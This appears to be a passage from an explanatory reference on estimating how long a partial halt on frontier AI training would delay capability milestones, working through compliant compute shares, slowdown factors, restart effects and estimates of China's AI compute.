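# Estimating how long a partial halt on frontier AI training delays frontier capability

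## What a partial halt is and what these models calculate

A halt on frontier AI training is a rule, an agreement or a voluntary decision under which developers stop making AI models more capable than the best existing ones, which are called the frontier. Training is the computation that produces or improves a model. Inference is the computation that runs a finished model for its users, and a halt does not restrict it. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) gives the example that if developers stopped building anything more powerful tomorrow, people would go on using today's ChatGPT.

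A halt on frontier AI training is partial when some developers or states, the participants, observe it and others do not. Non-participants either refuse openly or cheat in secret. Both groups keep training, so one of them may eventually reach the level at which the participants stopped and then pass it. A partial halt therefore delays frontier capability, and the practical question is by how many months or years.

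Nobody has yet observed a partial halt on frontier AI training. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026, but a short pause at one company provides very little evidence about a halt of several years by a group of states. Any estimate of the delay in years therefore comes from a model and is only as reliable as that model's assumptions.

Proposals differ in what they would stop. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, published a list of options, *How to pace the US frontier*, in August 2026. The first option is a mandatory temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. One way to enforce it would be to make companies spend all their computing power on inference. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and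 colleagues, 2025) goes further. It presents a draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that bans both large training runs and research into better AI algorithms. This difference affects any estimate of the delay, because a ban on training runs alone leaves participants' researchers free to discover methods that non-participants can pick up.

### Why some compute stays outside

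Some compute (computing power, or the amount of calculation it performs) escapes a halt because some states decline to join. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition, and they expect nearly all other states to follow, under sanctions if necessary. They think that without this enforcement, the next closest actor would catch up in a couple of years. Scott Alexander, describing a rival proposal by the AI Futures Project in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), is less worried about third countries because he thinks none of them can do much with AI. That may be true given their present stock of chips, but it is a weaker assumption for the deal he describes, which is meant to last a decade or more.

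Other compute escapes the halt because somebody hides it. Most AI chips sit in data centers that draw as much electricity as power plants produce, and these are hard to conceal. Inspectors could trace most of the rest through the customer records of chip companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. According to Alexander's summary, the AI Futures Project therefore estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and it assumes that a covert project gets the remaining 1.5 percent. No government has attempted such a search, so the figure is an informed guess. Small errors in it matter, because if inspectors found 97 percent instead, the hidden project would have twice as many chips, even though the compliant total would barely change.

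A partial halt still permits some training. Regulators measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic a chip performs. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted prohibits runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. The upper limit is just below the compute used to train some well-known models of 2025, such as the Chinese DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). As methods improve, a permitted run of the same size produces a better model each year.

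*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses historical data to examine how much research could continue under such a cap. It catalogs 36 innovations in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a language model) used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how many operations each took to develop and the speed of the hardware involved. Among the innovations that used significant resources, compute requirements doubled each year. If that trend continued, a fixed cap would restrict research more over time. Research under the cap complicates the accounting, however, because it uses compute that complies with the halt.

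### Compute, and what software makes of it

FLOP measure a quantity of calculation. The models measure a stock of chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), converting every kind of chip into the number of Nvidia H100s (a data-center chip from 2022) that would do the same work. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak. If a developer gets 40 percent of that in practice, 10,000 H100s reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about three days, and 100 reach it in nine and a half months.

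Research compute is the part of a company's computing power that it uses to run experiments, train models, and run AI systems that do research, rather than serve customers. Only this part advances the frontier, and two companies with the same number of chips can have very different amounts of it.

The other half of progress is software. Software efficiency is the capability that a unit of training compute yields with current methods, and algorithmic progress is its yearly growth. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* measures single improvements by their compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 2x means that a developer gets the same result with half the compute. The article cites Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that companies regularly find gains of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and very occasionally 10x. Gains multiply if the improvements do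 not interfere with one another, so four gains of 1.2x combine to about 2x. When Epoch AI combined three known improvements in a small model, the gain was about 3.5x. Here, "the same result" means the same error in predicting text, which is convenient to measure but quite different from the ability to do a researcher's job.

Effective compute is training compute weighted by the efficiency of the developer's software at the time. Suppose a developer uses 10^25 FLOP for training in one year, with methods whose efficiency counts as 1. The next year it uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP with methods twice as efficient, which adds 6 × 10^25. Its total effective compute is now 7 × 10^25, although its chips have performed only 4 × 10^25 operations. If it had used only 10^25 FLOP in the second year, it would still have added 2 × 10^25, twice as much as in the first year, purely because its methods had improved.

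A common shortcut multiplies all the operations performed so far by today's efficiency, which in this example gives 8 × 10^25. Its error is small while spending grows fast but becomes large when spending falls sharply, because it counts earlier operations as if they had used methods discovered later.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* puts the recent growth of effective compute for AI training at about tenfold a year. Part of that growth comes from more chips and part from better methods. A non-participant that cannot get more chips keeps only the growth from better methods, and that growth slows because finding them takes experiments, which need chips.

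### From compliance to years

The calculation has four steps. The numbers in them here are invented, and round, to show how one step feeds the next.

1. From compliant share to compute ratio. The compliant share, *c*, is the fraction of the world's AI compute that participants hold. Speed depends on a comparison between two projects, so the models need the compute ratio, *k*: the leading project's research compute before the halt, divided by the usable research compute of the strongest non-participant. Say that *c* is 0.9, that the leader was using 20 percent of the world's compute for research, and that one non-participant can put half of the outside tenth to the same use. Then *k* is 20 divided by 5, or 4. If ten equal projects shared the outside tenth, *k* would be 20, with *c* exactly as before.

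2. From compute ratio to slowdown factor. The slowdown factor, *N*, is how many times longer a project with *k* times less compute takes to cover the same stretch of capability. *N* normally comes out below *k*. A team short of chips drops its least promising experiments first, and good ideas come from people as well as from hardware. Say that *N* is 3.

3. From starting gap to catch-up time. The raw lead is how many months ago the leader was where the follower is now. Catch-up time is how many months the follower needs to reach the level at which the leader halted. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying restraint between two rival countries, draws the same distinction under the name "calendar lag" for the raw lead. With a raw lead of six months and an *N* of 3, a follower working alone would need about 18 months.

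4. From all of these to a delay. The delay is the difference between the date at which anyone first reaches some chosen capability with the halt and the date without it. If the leader had been two years short of that capability, the follower needs its 18 months to draw level and six years for the rest, so the capability arrives five and a half years late.

Diffusion, meaning progress that followers make using methods, models or data that originate with the leader, complicates the third step. Followers read the leader's papers, hire its staff, train on its models' answers and sometimes steal from it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without diffusion. A raw lead of half a year is therefore by itself a poor guide to how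 long a halted leader would stay in front, because the follower can still absorb the leader's past work but the supply of new work ends.

The fourth step involves the longest extrapolation. The hypothetical follower takes seven and a half years in total, and the calculation keeps *N* at 3 throughout. A non-participant that can buy or make chips would get more of them during that time.

### Where the models come from

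Forecasters built these models for purposes other than estimating the effect of a halt. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, published a report by Tom Davidson on AI "takeoff speeds". He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that this would take 10,000 times as much effective compute, and he then simulated how fast effective compute would grow. His simulation is what economists call a semi-endogenous growth model, in which research effort drives progress and each improvement is harder to find than the last. Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model combines similar calculations with a model of the whole economy. The AI Futures Model, from the AI Futures Project, forecasts when AI will take over AI research.

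All of these models convert a path for compute into a path for capability. To study a restriction, a modeler can enter a lower path for compute and compare the dates at which capabilities arrive. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) applied a forecast model to slower growth in compute. They measured capability by the time horizon of the research organization METR, which tracks how long a task, in human working time, AI systems can complete. In 2026, *Agreements Have a Clock* set out a model with a leader, a follower and diffusion between them. The AI Futures Project used its own model to study particular policies, and some of the estimated delays are short. For example, Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues sets dangerous capabilities back by a median of two or three days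 in the model, which he thinks is slightly too low.

A weakness of the adaptation is that it depends on assumptions about how research works. Compute and time horizons both grew at constant rates between 2019 and 2025, as Whitfill and colleagues note, so the data alone cannot show how time horizons would change if compute stopped growing. Whitfill and colleagues use a model that rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems keep improving their own software at a runaway pace on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought, by contrast, gives about a 60 percent probability that software progress would keep accelerating, at least for a time, after the first speed-up from automated research. If it did, a project with few chips and good automated researchers could progress much faster than the historical trend suggests.

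### Why the number is wanted now

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project released *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. According to the project, it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress and argued that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make their systems safe.

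Amodei did not ask for a halt, and his November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland replied on 1 December that the United States should pause as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown, because making the risk very small would take many years and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Both men accept that the lead limits what one country can do alone. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large the lead would have to be and finding nobody with a clear answer.

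The figures in this argument also run to different end points. Amodei's year or two ends at "critical levels of capability", and Plan A's ten years end at superintelligence. Scher and colleagues write that an American pause alone might gain around six months, but they count only until the nearest Chinese company catches up, and they add that nobody knows how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence.

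## Define the delay before estimating it

Before calculating the delay from a partial halt, a forecaster has to choose a capability milestone and a forecast for the world without a halt, and decide whose arrival at the milestone counts. Two forecasters who agree about chips and algorithms can still give estimates that differ by years if they make these choices differently.

Two milestones recur in the 2026 models. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* defines the first, the Automated Coder, as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The second is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) calls the time between them the takeoff period and adopts the AI Futures Project's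 estimate that a leader at full speed would cross it in 18 months. A halt that begins once the Automated Coder exists is too late to delay that milestone but may delay TED-AI by years.

After a halt begins, the first to reach the milestone could be a non-participant training openly, a covert project, or a participant that restarts after the halt ends or collapses. The delay lasts until the first of them does. Suppose an open non-participant would need ten years from the start of the halt and a covert project would need twelve. If the participants never restart, the milestone is reached in year ten. If they restart after five years and need one more year to finish, it is reached in year six. Reaching it in secret counts too, even if the participants only learn of it later.

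Counting the first arrival shows when the capability exists anywhere, but it can mislead someone who wants to know how much danger the halt removes, because the second arrival may also be dangerous. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan, compares two rules for when the danger ends, in a case where a leader and a follower both pause for 24 months while continuing safety research. The probability of catastrophe is 7 percent if all danger ends when the first country reaches TED-AI, and 79 percent if each country remains dangerous until it reaches TED-AI itself. Both percentages depend on an assumed 75 percent risk for a leader that never slows down, so they mainly show how much the choice of rule matters.

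### The formula for one non-participant

The simplest case has participants that never restart and a single non-participant that matters. Four quantities then determine the delay:

- *C* is the non-participant's catch-up time.
- *N* is its slowdown factor, measured against the leader's research compute at the halt.
- *d* is the time the leader would have needed from the halt point to the milestone with its compute and labor frozen at their level on the day of the halt.
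- *b* is the time the leader would have needed with both growing as usual.

The non-participant reaches the halted frontier after *C* years and covers the remaining distance in *N* × *d* years. Without the halt, the leader would have arrived after *b* years. So:

delay = *C* + *N* × *d* − *b*

If *C* is 1 year, *N* is 6, *d* is 1.5 years and *b* is 1 year, the non-participant draws level after 1 year and needs 9 more, so it arrives after 10 years. The leader would have arrived after 1 year, so the delay is 9 years. If *N* is 3 instead, the non-participant needs 4.5 years after drawing level, and the delay is also 4.5 years.

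The middle term accounts for most of the estimated delay. An error of one in *N* changes the estimate by a year and a half, while a six-month error in *C* changes it by six months.

*N* multiplies *d* rather than *b* because it compares two projects whose inputs both stay constant. The earlier example of a leader two years short of its goal set *d* equal to *b*, which gave a delay of 5.5 years. But if that leader's research capacity had been doubling every year, two years of normal progress would have taken 4.3 years on frozen inputs, and the delay would be about 12.5 years.

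The formula's most questionable assumption is that the non-participant's inputs stay fixed. This suits a covert project living off a hidden stock of chips, or a country that export controls actually cut off, but it poorly suits a country with its own chip industry. If the non-participant in the first example, with *N* at 6, doubles its research capacity every year once it has drawn level, the nine years shrink to about 2.9, and so does the delay. With *N* at 3 the delay is about 2 years, so *N* matters much less when the non-participant can keep expanding.

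With several non-participants, the forecaster works out *C* + *N* × *d* for each and takes the smallest value. The project with the most chips will not necessarily have the smallest value. A covert project inside a participating state might already have a copy of the frontier model, which would put its *C* close to zero, but it would probably have fewer chips and therefore a larger *N*.

### A halt's length is not its delay

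A three-year halt normally delays a milestone by less than three years, even if everyone complies, because participants restart with whatever compute has accumulated in the meantime.

In the model from *Agreements Have a Clock*, installed compute doubles every six months whether or not anyone is training, and quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year. A leader that does not pause crosses the takeoff period in 18 months. If the leader pauses for 36 months at the Automated Coder and then returns to full speed, it reaches TED-AI at month 39.6. The delay is 39.6 minus 18, or 21.6 months.

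After the restart, the leader needs only 3.6 months to get through the takeoff period, which would otherwise have taken 18. At the leader's starting capacity, with no growth, the same work would take 31.7 months. Three years of annual doubling make capacity eight times as large, which cuts the time to just under four months, and growth during those months cuts it further to 3.6.

With shorter pauses, the delay is an even smaller fraction of the pause. After a 12-month pause the leader has 11.2 months to go, so the delay is 5.2 months. After a 24-month pause it has 6.5 months to go, so the delay is 12.5 months.

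This calibration is illustrative. Gan took the 18 months from a judgment by the AI Futures Project and assumed the rates of compute growth and of return on compute. None of these inputs uses data from an actual pause.

The delay depends heavily on what happens to investment during a halt. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extreme models of a restart. In one, progress resumes at its old rate, so the delay equals the length of the pause, which is 36 months in Gan's case. In the other, developers jump to where they would have been without the pause. In Gan's case, the leader would then pass the milestone as soon as the pause ended in month 36, a delay of 18 months. Gan's figure of 21.6 months is near the bottom of that range.

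AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in the middle, though it doesn't claim to know where, and gives reasons to doubt a full catch-up. Developers learn from each training run how to do the next, larger one, and better models bring in revenue and investors, which pay for more chips. A halt interrupts both processes. Gan assumes that compute grows at the same rate whatever the rules, and lists this as a limitation of the model. If investors bought fewer chips during a three-year pause, the delay would be longer than 21.6 months, and if nobody added any chips until the restart, it would be the full 36 months.

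Regulators could also lengthen the delay by limiting how much compute developers can use for research after the pause. Gan shows that a developer that waits a year can follow its original path, exactly one year late, with an eighth of its compute instead of half. After three years, the required share would be under 1 percent. If the rules capped research at the required share, every milestone would be late by exactly the length of the pause. But a cap under 1 percent would be hard to enforce while the rest of a developer's chips serve customers, and any plan that relies on one should make that clear.

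Without rationing, a single pause delays each milestone by a different amount. In the 36-month case, the first step beyond the Automated Coder comes 36 months late, the halfway point of Gan's capability scale 23.7 months late, and TED-AI 21.6 months late. Gan judges a path by its largest delay at any level, because a rival could overtake at any of them. For someone worried about TED-AI itself, the relevant delay is 21.6 months.

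The case also shows why first arrival has to include participants in the pause. Gan's follower keeps training throughout the pause and passes the frozen frontier after 12 months. *Agreements Have a Clock* reports that the leader still reaches TED-AI first, because the follower's own research is much slower and it no longer has a leader to learn from. If the leader never restarted, the follower would reach TED-AI at about month 48 under the same equations, a delay of 30 months. The leader's restart therefore brings the milestone forward by more than eight months, even though the follower was ahead at the restart.

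### How near the milestone the halt begins

Both *d* and *b* shrink as the leader approaches the milestone, but *d* shrinks faster. They differ because the leader's inputs would have grown along the way. Over a few months that growth is small, so frozen and growing inputs give nearly the same answer. Over several years, the leader would have done most of the work with compute that did not exist on the day of the halt.

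If research capacity grows at a constant rate *g*, and research speed at any given level of capability is proportional to that capacity, then *d* = (e^(*gb*) − 1) / *g*. If capacity doubles every year, *g* is 0.69. The table applies this to a non-participant with frozen inputs and a *C* of 1 year.

| *b* (years) | *d* (years) | Delay if *N* = 3 | Delay if *N* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
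| 1 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 12.0 | 25.0 |

The middle row is close to the earlier example, which rounded *d* up to 1.5. The bottom row is unreliable as a literal estimate because it requires a non-participant to add no chips for a quarter of a century, and almost any of the inputs could change over that long a period. It still supports the general pattern that, if outsiders' stock of compute is fixed, an early halt delays the milestone much more than a late one.

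For a participant that restarts, by contrast, a pause causes more delay if it begins later. In Gan's model, a 36-month pause that begins 18 months short of TED-AI delays it by 21.6 months. The same equations give a delay of 33.4 months if the pause begins three months short. A leader that stops earlier has more work left to speed up with its accumulated compute. So the start time that gives the longest delay depends on whether outsiders or restarting participants are likely to reach TED-AI first.

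### Which forecast to start from

The value of *b* comes from a forecast for a world without a halt, and such forecasts can change a lot in a few months. In the AI Futures Project's update for the first quarter of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. A later update shortened the project's timelines slightly further.

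For a halt that starts on a fixed calendar date, a revision of that size can outweigh any other input to the formula. Suppose a halt begins at the start of 2027, *C* is 1 year, *N* is 3, and research capacity would have doubled every year. If the Automated Coder was due at the end of 2029, the delay is about 28 years. If it was due in mid-2028, the delay is a little over 7 years. One quarterly revision by a single forecaster would cut the estimate by roughly three quarters. The formula is unusable for a milestone two decades away, because nobody can assume research capacity would double steadily for that long.

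A forecast that assumes no halt can't show when a non-participant would reach a given capability under one. The AI Futures Project points out that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, so a Chinese arrival date that assumes American companies keep advancing would be too early.

Tying the halt to a capability instead of a date removes much of the problem. If participants agree to stop when the Automated Coder appears, the formula no longer depends on whether that happens in 2028 or 2045, and *b* becomes the length of the takeoff period. Forecasts of that length also differ, but their medians fall within a narrower range. *Agreements Have a Clock* reports that the AI Futures Model's published medians run from 9 to 18 months, while the 90th percentiles run from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

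## Estimate the compute and researchers that stay outside the halt

The compliant share, *c*, does not determine the compute ratio, *k*, by itself. A share of 90 percent might suggest a *k* of 10, but several projects divide the compute on each side, and they may not use it equally well. A better calculation is:

*k* = *L* / ((1 − *c*) × *m* × *e*)

- *L* is the leading project's share of the world's AI compute before the halt.
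- 1 − *c* is the share that stays outside.
- *m* is the fraction of that outside compute that a single project can pool.
- *e* is how efficiently that project uses its compute, relative to the leader.

The formula is this reference's own bookkeeping, not a result from a published model.

Suppose *c* is 0.9, *L* is 0.2, *m* is 0.5 and *e* is 0.7. The strongest non-participant pools 5 percent of the world's compute and gets as much from it as the leader would from 3.5 percent. So *k* is 20 divided by 3.5, or about 5.7 rather than 10. The earlier example used the same shares but left out efficiency, so its *k* was 4.

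*L* and *c* count all AI compute, including the part that serves customers, so the formula assumes that both sides devote the same fraction of their compute to research. If the fractions differ, *k* has to be multiplied by the leader's fraction and divided by the non-participant's.

### The leader's compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute, owned or rented, five American developers were using at the end of 2025.

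| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Either OpenAI or Google DeepMind could have been the leader, since their intervals overlap so much. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates OpenAI's share at 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute. The range is wide because nobody outside the industry knows exactly how long new chips take to install. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

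An *L* of 0.2 is therefore too high for the end of 2025. Lowering *L* to 0.12 and leaving the other inputs unchanged reduces *k* from 5.7 to 3.4. An *L* of 0.2 may suit a later halt, because OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2025 while the world total tripled. At those rates, a 12 percent share would pass 20 percent in two years, though Epoch AI cautions that the data cover too short a period to establish a stable trend.

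*L* should measure what a project uses, which can be very different from what its parent company owns. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world's total. But it rents out much of this to other companies, including Anthropic, and uses some of the rest for other work, such as choosing which advertisements to show. Using Google's whole stock instead of Google DeepMind's part would roughly triple *k*.

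Only some of a developer's compute goes to research. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and the other half to serve customers, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's 2025 compute spending went to research and training. The equal-fractions assumption may be reasonable for a non-participant that also has customers. It fails for a covert project, which has no customers and can use nearly all its chips for research. If the leader used half of its compute for research, this halves *k*, from 5.7 to about 2.9.

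### China's compute

China is the most important potential non-participant because it has more AI compute than any country except the United States. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, relays an Epoch AI estimate that the United States received about 72 percent of the AI computing power supplied from 2022 to June 2026, and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China received about 18 percent of the chips but less than 10 percent of the computing power, because many of its chips are weaker.

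Other estimates of China's share vary from about 5 to about 14 percent, mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, but that figure excludes smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and gives a median estimate of 2.8 million H100e, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

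| Source of China's compute | Median (H100e) | Range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Compute rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

The estimate of *c* depends most on whether China can keep renting compute abroad. This compute is largely in Southeast Asia, and its owners could stop renting it out if their governments joined the halt. China would then have about 1.8 million H100e, or 9 percent of the 20 million sold worldwide, and *c* would be about 0.91. If the rentals continued, *c* would be about 0.86.

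A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on what Chinese developers need to train and serve their models, also came to about 2.8 million, but ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude. Epoch AI's figures for chips in Chinese hands give a similar total of about 1.7 million. That is just over 5 percent of 20 million, or about a million, plus the median of 660,000 smuggled H100e from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). This is weak confirmation because ChinaTalk took many of its chip counts from Epoch AI.

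By October 2026 China had access to more compute, but its share of the world total was similar. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China has access to 4.6 million H100e, about 1 million of it rented abroad. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts growth in the world's stock at about 3.3 times a year since 2022, and a more recent Epoch AI comparison puts it at 2.6 times in the year to mid-2026. Those rates imply a world total of roughly 40 to 55 million H100e, so China's share would be around a tenth.

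If the United States halted alone, *c* would be much lower. The Institute for Progress places about 75 percent of the world's AI compute in the United States, so the outside share would rise to about 25 percent. But China would have the same chips. If China were the strongest non-participant in both cases, *k* would not change, because the larger outside share would be offset by a smaller *m*. A forecaster who lowers *c* without adjusting *m* will overestimate the strength of the non-participants.

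### How much one project can pool

American companies give a rough guide to *m* when no government intervenes. If OpenAI uses 10 to 15 percent of the world's compute and the United States has 75 percent, the largest American developer uses about 13 to 20 percent of the national total. Chinese companies may divide their compute differently, but an *m* of about 0.15 is a reasonable starting point for a country outside the halt whose companies keep competing.

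A government that considered AI a national priority could pool much more compute. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* found that consolidating the United States' AI hardware in a national project might allow a training run about two years ahead of schedule. The chips would have to come from companies that use them for other products, which a government might accept for a few months but find harder to sustain for ten years.

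Chips in different places are also harder to combine. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied satellite images of one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They estimate that it has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and they expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. A country without very large sites can still run many experiments in parallel, since each needs only some of the chips. It would have more trouble with a single frontier-scale training run, so *m* may be higher for research than for the final training of a model.

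### How efficiently outsiders use it

If the leader gets 40 percent of its chips' peak performance and the non-participant gets 28 percent, *e* is 0.7. We need this correction because H100e measures only how many basic operations a chip can perform at its peak. Research also depends on memory, networking and software, and on how much of the time engineers can keep the chips busy.

The best available evidence for *e* concerns Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips. ChinaTalk counts 650,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips as about 499,000 H100e, or 0.77 H100e each. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek found that the 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100. Dividing 0.60 by 0.77 gives an *e* of about 0.78 for a project that used only these chips. This estimate excludes any losses from connecting thousands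 of them.

Networking lowers *e* further. Nvidia designed the H800 for China to comply with the first American export controls. It could perform as many operations as the H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. ChinaTalk counts each H800 as a full H100e, even though chips in a large training run must constantly exchange data. It also questions how well smuggled chips would work in large clusters, because Nvidia would not service them.

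Older chips can be at a much greater disadvantage when running AI models than when training them. This matters for a halt because some research compute runs automated researchers. The news article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) describes an Epoch AI index of how many AI agents a chip can serve at once. On this index, Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the capacity of the older H200. Epoch AI counts a GB300 as only about 2.5 H100e and an H200 as 1, so the GB300 serves about three times as many agents per H100e. A non-participant with only H200s, facing a leader with only GB300s, would have an *e* of about 0.3 for this work. The real disadvantage is probably smaller, since leaders also use older chips, and in a test with one model the GB300 reached only about half the capacity that the index predicted.

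Counting in H100e can also understate how useful a chip is. Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, with little arithmetic power but fast memory. ChinaTalk argues that the H20 may be better than an H100 for running models, yet counts China's 1.5 million H20s as only 224,000 H100e.

Older chips can still be useful for frontier work. The Institute for Progress finds that developers have kept using older generations to train frontier models for roughly four years. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still used mainly chips from the generation that includes the H100 and H200.

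National totals suggest that *e* and the research fraction combined could be well below 0.7. ServerNews reports that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training as China, while the Epoch AI shares imply a ratio of between 7 and 8 for all AI compute. Both could be right if China uses a smaller fraction of its compute for training than the United States does, or gets less out of it, which would lower the combined figure to about half. But the estimates come from different organizations, which may not count the same chips.

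Good engineering can make up for some of the missing hardware. Kyle Chan said in written testimony to the House select committee on China that Chinese developers have turned to algorithmic and engineering solutions because they lack compute. To avoid counting these gains twice, a forecaster should include gains from keeping more of the chips busy in *e* and leave gains from better training algorithms for a later step, which covers software efficiency.

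### A calculation with figures for the end of 2025

Using quantities of H100e avoids an easy mistake with percentages. OpenAI's 10 to 15 percent is a share of the chips in operation, while China's 9 percent is a share of all chips sold. Putting both in the formula would overstate *k*. Dividing OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e by the usable part of China's 1.8 million avoids the problem and gives these values:

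| | *m* = 0.15 | *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 0.4 | 16 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| *e* = 0.7 | 9.2 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| *e* = 1 | 6.4 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

The table assumes that China can no longer rent compute abroad and that both sides use the same fraction of their compute for research. China's capacity relative to OpenAI's depends heavily on whether the Chinese government pools the country's chips. At an *e* of 0.7, a Chinese company with 15 percent of those chips would have about a ninth of OpenAI's effective capacity. A national project with 90 percent would have about two thirds of it, even though American developers together have far more compute than China. This is because *k* compares the non-participant with only the leading project, which used a small part of America's compute.

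### Growth during the halt

These values describe the first day of a halt. After that, *k* falls as the non-participant adds chips. Chips added by participants do not raise it, because the leader's research compute is fixed at its first-day level.

The Institute for Progress forecasts that the compute China can access will grow from 4.6 million H100e to 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews. That increase would reduce a *k* of 5.7 to about 3. However, the forecast does not account for a halt, and much of the growth depends on countries that might participate in one. Rented compute makes up about 1.8 million of the additional 4.2 million H100e, and American-designed chips are forecast to provide about 65 percent of China's compute in 2027.

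Domestic production would be harder for participants to stop. *Introducing Plan A* points out that only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories can make them. That makes production easier to stop if all the relevant countries join, but Huawei designs chips in China and the Chinese company SMIC manufactures them. However, ServerNews cites an Epoch AI estimate that the chips Huawei produces in 2026 will have less than 4 percent of the computing power of those Nvidia ships, mainly because China is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

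Continued chip purchases could therefore add more compute than domestic factories in the short run. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the American rules of early 2026 would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s. That would be about a million H100e, more than half of what China held at the end of 2025. Actual sales may be far lower. The Institute for Progress reported that Nvidia had made 250,000 H200s for China and had reportedly shifted capacity to newer chips for American customers.

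The Institute for Progress argues that buying foreign chips would add to China's total compute instead of just replacing domestic chips, because Huawei cannot meet Chinese demand even at peak production and the government is likely to keep requiring some buyers to use domestic chips. It estimates that without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much compute from chips produced in 2026 as China, depending on how one measures the performance of Nvidia's newer chips.

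A halt could also make more chips available to non-participants. Chip factories are currently oversubscribed, so a chip made for China generally means one fewer for an American customer. If participants stopped buying chips for training, manufacturers would have spare capacity and a reason to look for other buyers. Whether the extra chips reached non-participants would depend on export controls, so a forecaster needs to specify those controls along with the halt.

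When a later step of the calculation models this growth, *k* should stay at its first-day value. Lowering *k* to account for the non-participant's future chips would count those chips twice, because the later step already includes them.

### Hidden compute

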